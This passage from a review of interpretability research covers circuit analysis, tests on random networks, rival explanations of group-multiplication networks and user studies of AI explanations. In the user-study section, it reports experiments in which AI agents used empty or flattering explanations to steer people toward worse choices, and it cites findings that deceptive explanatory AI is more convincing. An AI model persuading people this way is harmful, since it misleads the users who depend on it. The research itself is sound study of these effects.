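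A failure to find differences is convincing only if the tests could have found them. The team therefore trained small networks to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from memory when they saw another. Direct experiments confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed a very small effect in the Pythia models, or specialization at a finer level than connections between components.

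The large shared core does not necessarily contradict the results from GPT-2, because the teams asked different questions. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with little in common, while Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search under different conditions. How much structure the circuits share also depends on how experimenters treat the connections outside the circuit. When Chen and colleagues ran the same search method, ACDC, on GPT-2 and replaced those connections with activations from other prompts, 174 connections appeared in every circuit, about half of the average circuit's 353. When they set the outside connections to zero instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections and had only 302 in common.

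The search method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two methods to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks responsible for each of six tasks. It measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For that method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Such a circuit may contain parts that the model needs, but it reveals little about how the model does a particular task, such as addition. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between examples that the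 neurons common to at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical circuit.

### Alternative groups of neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by showing that disabling a group of neurons changes the model's answer. For example, when the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons associated with *The Lion King* from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model answered a riddle with "Simba" instead of the correct "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be disabled to cause such a change and whether disabling different neurons could also cause it.

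The study used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one about The Lion King in which the model has to identify Simba before it can name Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one, in this case Simba. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had between four and eight neurons, depending on the model. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 neurons changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

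These alternatives need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total effect would change the answer. Two separate subsets can each change the answer only if the whole group's effect is about twice what is needed. This fits Yavuz's finding that alternatives were common when the model only slightly preferred its original answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13). Yavuz treats this finding as exploratory, having chosen the line between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the results.

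In a separate experiment in the study, setting 12 neurons to zero made Qwen3-0.6B much less confident about capital cities, reducing the gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This result could mean either that the neurons store facts about capitals or that they supply a constant signal the model needs. Swapping activations between questions could distinguish these explanations. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons therefore seem to supply a constant signal, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

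### Deciding when two interpretations are equivalent

If different circuits can carry out the same computation, researchers need a way to tell whether two explanations disagree or describe the same mechanism differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, adding by carrying the 1 is not equivalent to adding by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, even though both give correct sums, because a network can use one method without the other.

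Nobody can examine every possible implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. Given two models, the software makes variants of each by altering components that play no part in the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model. Each of $n$ rounds includes one comparison starting from each model. If $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close, then

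$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

With 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the models' own variants win 10 of them, the activations cannot distinguish the two models, and the score is 1. If they win all 20, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. Each network checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score reflected that two ways of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting.

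They then applied it to the task of completing sentences with "Mary". Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the score is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one in the same family. They still would not know which interpretation is correct, since two models can match without anyone knowing what either is doing.

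The method also relies on knowing which components play no part in the task. Sun and Toneva identified these from the published circuits for GPT-2 and Pythia. But the results of Chen and colleagues show that a component outside one faithful circuit may belong to another. Altering such a component might change the computation that the variant is supposed to preserve. Repeating the comparison with several circuits for each model would show how much the scores depend on the choice of circuit.

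## Tests on random networks and on small networks that can be fully analysed

Sun and Toneva could check their score because they had written the networks' algorithms by hand. Researchers can also test a method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism the method finds in it is an error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a similar check in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common analysis identified spots in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested so many spots that some passed by chance.

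The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the network and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. They counted a correlation as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Several were significant, as expected, since 200 such comparisons yield about ten false positives on average. A standard correction for multiple comparisons, which the researchers deliberately left out, would remove them. But a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a layer's activations, also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, probably because a random network still passes on information about which words a review contains.

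### Readable explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The best-known test of this kind is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper starts from the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose saliency map is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. A map that stays the same when a network's weights are randomized therefore cannot show what the network learned. The researchers randomized all the weights at once, then cumulatively layer by layer from the output, then one layer at a time with the others left unchanged. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels.

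*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that had trained on random labels and classified digits no better than chance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method whose maps showed the outline of a bird however much of the network was random. The method multiplies the derivative at each pixel by the pixel's own value, so the picture shows through whatever the derivatives are. A viewer could easily take the outline as a sign that the network had recognised the bird.

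Passing a test on random networks is a minimum requirement, since a method that drew different noise for every network would also pass. Failing is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, but it passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

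Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem for language models. These networks learn to rebuild another network's activations from a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so a language model writes a description of each one from the passages that activate it most. To score a description, researchers mark words in new passages and ask a language model which markings fit the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gets 0.5.

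Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, and the scores fell almost to 0.5.

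The control suggests why the random models scored so well. If a random network always receives the same vector for "serendipitous", a latent can respond to that word, and a description saying so will be true. The descriptions were therefore often accurate, but they described the text more than anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by counting how many different words each latent responded to. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but still to only one or a few in random models. The result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained model, though the researchers do not claim that the method finds nothing of interest.

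### Matching any algorithm to any network

Experiments that overwrite activations, such as the interchange interventions on the XOR networks, can also mislead, although they seem safer because they change what the network does. A step of the supposed algorithm need not correspond to particular neurons, so software often first learns an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which stand for the step. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task will fit any network that performs the task.

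The most important technical assumptions in their proof are that different inputs always produce different activations in a layer, and that every output is reachable from some activations in that layer. A false match can arise, for example, when a network adds 36 and 59. Suppose that this sum produces a pattern of activations that no other sum produces. A complicated enough map can work like a lookup table and list this pattern under "carry = 1". When the experimenter changes the carry to 0, the map supplies whatever activations make the network output 85, the answer the school method gives if one forgets to carry. The experiment then counts as evidence that the network carries, even if it has no such step.

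The proof does not show that software could learn such maps from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. One small network received two pairs of vectors and had to answer true if the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both, and false otherwise. With random weights and the most flexible map, it matched the proposed algorithm in over 80% of interventions, on a task with only two possible answers. The researchers also tested Pythia models on completing a sentence with "Mary". For untrained models of every size, flexible maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm on test sentences. Such maps also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

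Linear maps were a much better test. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in line with the model's success at the task. These experiments are therefore informative largely because the map is restricted to linear functions. That restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

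### Comparing results with random networks

One response is to make the random network part of every experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on the real network and on $B$ randomized versions, then calculating

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the real network and $T_b$ is the score on random version $b$. If 7 out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, $\hat p$ is $8/101 \approx 0.08$, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the threshold, provided that the real one beats them all.

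The test changed the results of some standard probing experiments. In trained BERT, probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. A third experiment used Pythia's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before processing them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the last layer.

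A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. For example, BERT's early and late layers carry information about parts of speech, but probes can read much of it from random layers too. Randomizing the whole network tests whether training made a difference, whereas keeping the embeddings and randomizing the rest tests whether training the later layers did. Either way, a pass shows only that the randomized network does worse. It does not show that the trained network uses the information, and it cannot distinguish between explanations with equal scores, such as the 159 mappings that fit one XOR network perfectly.

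### Networks that learn group multiplication

Researchers have compared rival explanations more closely on a kind of network small enough to test on every possible input. Its task is to combine rearrangements. If three cards are in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB. There are six ways to rearrange three cards, and doing any two in succession gives the same result as one of the six. Mathematicians call such a system a group and call combining two of its members multiplication.

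The disputed networks learned $S_5$, the group of 120 rearrangements of five cards, which has 14,400 pairs to multiply. The network receives only arbitrary labels for two rearrangements $x$ and $y$, and gives every possible answer $z$ a score:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\bigr].$$

Neuron $i$ adds a number for $x$ to a number for $y$, and the function ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. The result raises or lowers the score of each answer $z$ according to the weight $u_i(z)$. The score also includes a constant $c(z)$, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. These networks first memorise their training examples and, much later, learn to multiply pairs that were not among them.

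Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks combine rearrangements using matrices. Each rearrangement of cards has a grid of zeros and ones, and multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. The trace, which is the sum of a grid's diagonal, is the number of cards that stay in place. An answer $z$ can be checked by combining $x$ and $y$ and then undoing $z$. With three cards, the trace is 3 if $z$ is right, because every card is back where it started, and 1 or 0 if $z$ is wrong. A system of matrices like this is a representation of the group, and the proposed algorithm uses irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones. In one $S_5$ network, two irreducible representations accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the embedding weights but only 59% of the variance in the output scores.

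Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that most neurons check where particular cards end up. With three cards, for example, a neuron could check whether card A finishes third. This depends on where $x$ puts A and which position $y$ moves to third place. The neuron could add 2, 0 or −2 when $x$ puts A in position 1, 2 or 3, and −2, 0 or 2 when $y$ moves the card in position 1, 2 or 3 to third place. The total is zero exactly when the two positions match, which means A finishes third. A positive total favours answers in which A finishes elsewhere. The ReLU turns negative totals into zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. With five cards, 25 such checks identify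 every rearrangement.

The rearrangements that put A in a given position form a coset, and in almost every neuron the numbers depended mainly on which coset a rearrangement belonged to. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well.

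### Interventions that both networks passed

Stander and colleagues knew that observations alone could mislead them, so they altered the networks in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later made the same alterations to networks that had learned to add hours on a clock with 53 hours. Since 53 is prime, this group has no smaller group inside it apart from the trivial one, and hence no useful cosets. The coset account cannot be true of these networks. The mean accuracies were as follows:

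| Alteration | Five cards | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention affected both kinds of network in the same direction. The coset account would probably have passed these tests even if it had been false, so they did not verify it.

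Stander and colleagues had emphasised that replacing ReLU with the absolute value also made the networks more confident in their correct answers. They called this a strange property that the matrix account does not predict. Wu and colleagues give a more general reason for it. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$, and the $t/2$ parts roughly cancel across neurons in the circuits they describe, the replacement approximately doubles the scores, which makes any network that is already right more confident.

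### A third account

Wu and colleagues think that both teams described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. Rearranging three cards is like turning or flipping an equilateral triangle, which always moves corners onto corners. For $S_5$, the commonest shape has five corners in four dimensions. In the networks that fit the account, the numbers in each neuron come from two corners, $b$ and $b'$, and from a direction $a$ that all the neurons for that shape share, and every pair of corners has a neuron. The score of an answer then depends only on $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which measures how far $z$ is from the right answer:

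$$F(g) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} \bigl(b \cdot g b'\bigr)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[a \cdot (b - b')\bigr].$$

When $z$ is right, $g$ leaves every corner where it is. The product $b \cdot gb'$ is largest when $g$ moves $b'$ onto $b$, which lowers the score. But if $b$ and $b'$ are the same corner, the ReLU is zero, so leaving corners in place does not lower the score.

The triangle is small enough to work out in full. If its corners are one unit from the centre, $b \cdot b'$ is 1 for the same corner and −1/2 for different ones. If we also choose $a$ so that $a \cdot b$ is 1, 0 and −1 for the three corners, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. The scores depend only on $g$, so the right answer scores at least 1.5 more than any wrong answer for all 36 pairs of rearrangements.

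Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's numbers for $x$ or for $y$ have the form they describe if and only if the numbers have both of the properties that the two teams had found. The teams' observations were therefore compatible, even though the teams had inferred incompatible algorithms from them. The new account also explains why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first needs 5 corners and so at least 25 of a network's 128 neurons, while the second needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

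### Compact proofs

A good fit to earlier observations had not been enough to establish the other two accounts, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, called a compact proof. They turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest margin by which its right answers win.
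3. Use the real network's weights to limit how far its scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

Suppose the idealized margin is 1.5. If using the real network's scores could reduce it by at most 1, the real answer must be right. If the reduction could be as large as 2, the answer may still be right, but the proof does not guarantee it. A false explanation will usually produce a weak guarantee, but it cannot produce a false one, because the third step compares the idealized network with the real one.

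The program also has to be faster than testing every pair of inputs, since otherwise the explanation would contribute nothing. Testing every pair takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size. With the third account, the second step needs only one run of the idealized network, because the margin is always the same, and the whole calculation takes time proportional to the square of the group's size. For $S_5$, the calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair.

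Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, with an average true accuracy of 100%. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The new account guaranteed 50.4% on average, with at least 95% for 45 networks and close to zero for about half. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that another 45 departed from the account. In some, the direction $a$ varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of corners had no neuron. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams had observed in individual neurons, so checking those properties would not have shown which networks departed from the account.

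The coset account did badly because it leaves many details unspecified, and a proof has to cover the worst case for each of them. In the three-card example, the values 2, 0 and −2 could be any three different numbers and the totals would still cancel when the positions match. But if two of the numbers are nearly equal, the neuron hardly responds to some mismatches. The account also specifies little about the output weights and omits the constants $c(z)$.

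Wu and colleagues treat the 0% as weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement and they may have been too pessimistic. They also wrote the program for this rival account themselves, which is another reason for caution. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, since it is hard to reach with little computation unless the explanation describes the weights well. The comparison of running times slightly favours the method because it leaves out the work of finding the explanation. That step was unreliable enough that they ran it several times for each network and kept the best result.

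### Explanatory virtues

The dispute also prompted Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, to collect criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between explanations. They note that researchers had two inconsistent accounts of one kind of network and no agreed criteria for choosing between them. They call their criteria explanatory virtues and regard them as signs that an explanation is true. The simplest is accuracy, the probability $P(\mathbf{x} \mid E)$ of the observed data $\mathbf{x}$ if explanation $E$ is correct. Accuracy did not settle this dispute, because the results of the interventions were to be expected whether or not the networks used cosets.

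A related virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation accounts for several observations together:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(\mathbf{x} \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

If an explanation gives each of two facts a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the explanation scores $\log 2$. The third account does well on this measure because it derives both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern from a single structure.

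Ayonrinde and Jaburi think three other virtues matter most when choosing between explanations, but these are harder to apply. The first is simplicity, which they measure by the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it. The coset account posits fewer things than the third account, which needs representations, corners and a shared direction. But it is simpler partly because it leaves out details needed to rebuild the network.

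Another virtue is being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance between accuracy and complexity. Formally, the explanation $E$ is a local maximum of $\log P(\mathbf{x} \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity. The coset account seems easy to vary, since so many different numbers would satisfy it. Whether it fails the formal definition depends on how much complexity $k$ assigns to specifying the numbers. Compact proofs make it unnecessary to settle this, because anything the explanation leaves open weakens the guarantee.

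The last of the three is fruitfulness, or success with data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. The third account explains which representations networks prefer, but this does not strictly count, because Chughtai and colleagues had already published the frequencies of those representations. Other mathematical groups are a better test, and the results on them are mixed. The account fitted about half of the networks trained on rearrangements of four cards, but only 22% of those trained on $A_5$, a group containing half of the rearrangements of five cards.

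Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that compact proofs are promising because they take many of the virtues into account. Jaburi helped develop the third account and its proofs, so their endorsement is not independent, but the $S_5$ results support it. The virtues are less useful for the 45 networks that departed from the third account. They could still be used to rank the three accounts of those networks, but the highest-ranked account would not fully explain how any of the networks multiplies.

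## Controlled experiments on what explanations do for users

An accurate explanation of a network is little use to someone who misreads it, so researchers also run experiments on the people who read explanations. These experiments measure whether people feel they understand a model, whether they can predict what it will do, whether they notice when it is wrong, and whether they make better decisions with its help.

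A gain on one of these measures does not necessarily bring a gain on another. Suppose you learn that the classifier trained on wolves and huskies relies on snow. You can now predict its answers, but you can catch its mistakes only if you can tell a husky from a wolf yourself, in which case you did not need the classifier. A friend who falsely believes that it looks at the ears may feel as well informed as you do. Another friend who knows nothing about how it works can still identify most animals by copying its answers, as long as it is usually right.

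### Felt understanding

Felt understanding is the easiest of these to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images produced by methods such as SHAP and LIME. Everyone saw each one twice, once alone and once with a written explanation by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Almost all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in felt understanding, though the experiment could not show that one caused the other.

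The study also did not test what participants had learned, and Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text may have given them an illusion of understanding. The texts also described benefits, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements and to end with how the chart helps real users. Its text about a system for inspecting circuit boards therefore told participants that heatmaps had made inspectors much more accurate, and felt understanding rose more for this system than for any other. Praise for a tool could raise people's trust in it without improving their understanding.

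Rozenblit and Keil found that people are overconfident about how well they understand everyday objects, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion among users of AI explanations. According to the summary of their results in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users felt that they understood a model after seeing its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. A possible reason, reviewed in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), is that simplified explanations of single decisions lead people to overestimate how well they understand the model's general behaviour.

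Explanations can persuade people even when they have no content. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues reported that "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no information, could still raise trust in an intelligent system. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations change what people do. Fifty participants chose a route on a map that showed the travel times. An AI agent then recommended a different route, usually a longer one, and gave an essentially meaningless explanation. All but six participants changed their route at least once. An agent that wrote at length about topography and traffic signals and another that compared its route only with worse ones each persuaded participants to switch more than 43% of the time. An agent that used general formulas succeeded 15% of the time, and one that used flattery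 succeeded 18% of the time.

Another agent gave bad advice without an explanation and succeeded only 10.7% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the effect of explanations because that agent also showed a table ranking the routes by speed, which made its bad advice easy to spot. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title and adds that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation.

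Explanations do not always make people feel better informed or more trusting. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who received counterfactual explanations during a loan task reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who received none. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised self-reported trust and lowered it for the most accurate classifier. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that full explanations of a software agent's behaviour also reduced trust, perhaps because they were too long or complex. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which would mean that differences in explainability account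 for less than 4% of the variation in trust.

### Predicting the model's behaviour

Many experimenters test understanding by asking participants to predict a model's output, a task known as forward simulation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this task in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with models that estimated apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its estimates better than people who could not. But they were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

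Few experiments vary how accurate the explanations are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes. Each curve had an added peak or an added valley, depending on its class. Random wobbles of similar size made these features hard to find. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve the AI had used, but people still had to work out that the difference between a peak and a valley mattered.

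For one group, the highlight was in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% when they were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The last two groups did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, but both were significantly more accurate than the 70% group.

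Felt understanding fell much less. The share of people who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% with fully correct heatmaps, 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. People's ratings of their understanding were only loosely related to how well they predicted, even with fully correct heatmaps, and almost unrelated in the other groups. These results suggest that people given an unchecked explanation could not tell how correct it was from their feeling of understanding.

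Correct heatmaps were not enough for everyone either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used, while nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of these 11 may have found it hard to put what they had learned into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning the AI's rule, which would have let them predict its behaviour but not explain it.

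*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* relies on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. Its observers were language models. Human observers may fail to predict the model's behavior because of their own difficulties rather than a fault in the explanation, as many did when shown correct heatmaps.

The heatmap experiment was artificial, which limits what it can show. Its AI followed a single rule and never made mistakes. Everyone saw a heatmap, so the results cannot show whether a bad one is worse than none. But the experiment controlled the heatmaps' accuracy, which is an important advantage over earlier work. Colin and colleagues, for instance, compared real explanation methods on images and found no clear link between measures of faithfulness and how well people predicted the model's output. Baer and colleagues point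 out that those methods' explanations also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden any effect of faithfulness.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI. One group saw point counterfactuals, which give a single changed version of the house, and another saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature. A third group saw feature importance scores, and a fourth saw no explanation. The interval group made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. The point group also did better than that group, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.079$).

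Röber and colleagues describe this as an improvement in people's understanding of the model, but the participants were estimating the true price with the AI's prediction in front of them. Relying more on a fairly accurate AI would have improved their estimates even if they didn't understand it, and the interval group did choose to rely on the AI more often later in the experiment. When participants were asked to predict the AI's output for new houses, the groups did not differ significantly. The study also found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, so it is not good evidence that intervals work better than points.

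In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) report more encouraging results on how well users can predict a model's decisions. They explained an AI's predictions for one task by relating them to its predictions for another. For example, a user who has learned how a model assesses the risk of heart disease might learn that body mass index counts equally towards the risk of diabetes, but that chest pain matters more for heart disease. People who received these explanations matched the AI's decisions on the second task better, and remembered its factors better, than people who received separate explanations or an explanation of only one task, but they had to put in more mental effort. Because the study compared different ways of explaining, it shows that presentation can affect tested understanding, but not how much people gain over having no explanation.

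### Catching the model's mistakes

An explanation can expose a flaw in a model, as LIME did when it highlighted the snow behind the husky. But users of language models mostly need to know whether a particular answer is wrong, and the explanation they see is often text a model generated to support that answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this using problems that most participants could not solve for themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight questions with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right. There were five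 groups of 25 people:

- *No explanation*: they saw only the question and the answer.
- *Reasoning trace*: they also saw the full text that DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering.
- *Summary*: they saw a shortened version of that text, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show.
- *One-sided explanation*: they saw an argument that the answer was correct, which another model had written afterwards.
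- *Two-sided explanation*: they saw arguments both for and against the answer.

Accuracy here means the share of judgements that were right, and recall means the share of correct answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people caught:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{caught}}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{caught} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{recall}.$$

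| Group | All answers accepted | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | False trust | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 47% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 48% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 42% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided | 57.3% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 53% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

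Palod and colleagues also directly report how often people accepted wrong answers, and their figures differ from the derived ones by at most a little over one percentage point.

People who read one-sided explanations or reasoning traces accepted more correct answers than people without explanations, but caught slightly fewer wrong ones. Two-sided explanations helped people accept more correct answers and catch more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues say no other kind of explanation improved both, but in their results the summaries also did, by smaller amounts. Reasoning traces led to the same accuracy as two-sided explanations, even though people who read the traces caught slightly fewer wrong answers than people without explanations.

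Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and they write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased it. By that definition, though, false trust was highest in the group without explanations, because the measure also depends on how many correct answers people accept. Given 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, people without explanations would have accepted about 60 of the correct ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would have been wrong. People with one-sided explanations would have accepted about 74 correct and 58 wrong answers, which lowers false trust to 44% despite the additional wrong answers accepted. The number of wrong answers people caught is therefore a better measure for assessing harm from wrong answers.

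The sample is too small to establish most of these differences, and the results include no significance tests. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if those judgements were independent, two groups could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance, and they were not independent because each person made four of them. The two-sided group's leads of 6 points over the group without explanations and 11 points over the one-sided group are well within that range. The rise in recall from 61% to about 75% with traces or one-sided explanations is right at its edge. The experiment gives some support to the idea that traces and one-sided explanations make people more accepting, but it only suggests that two-sided explanations help people catch errors.

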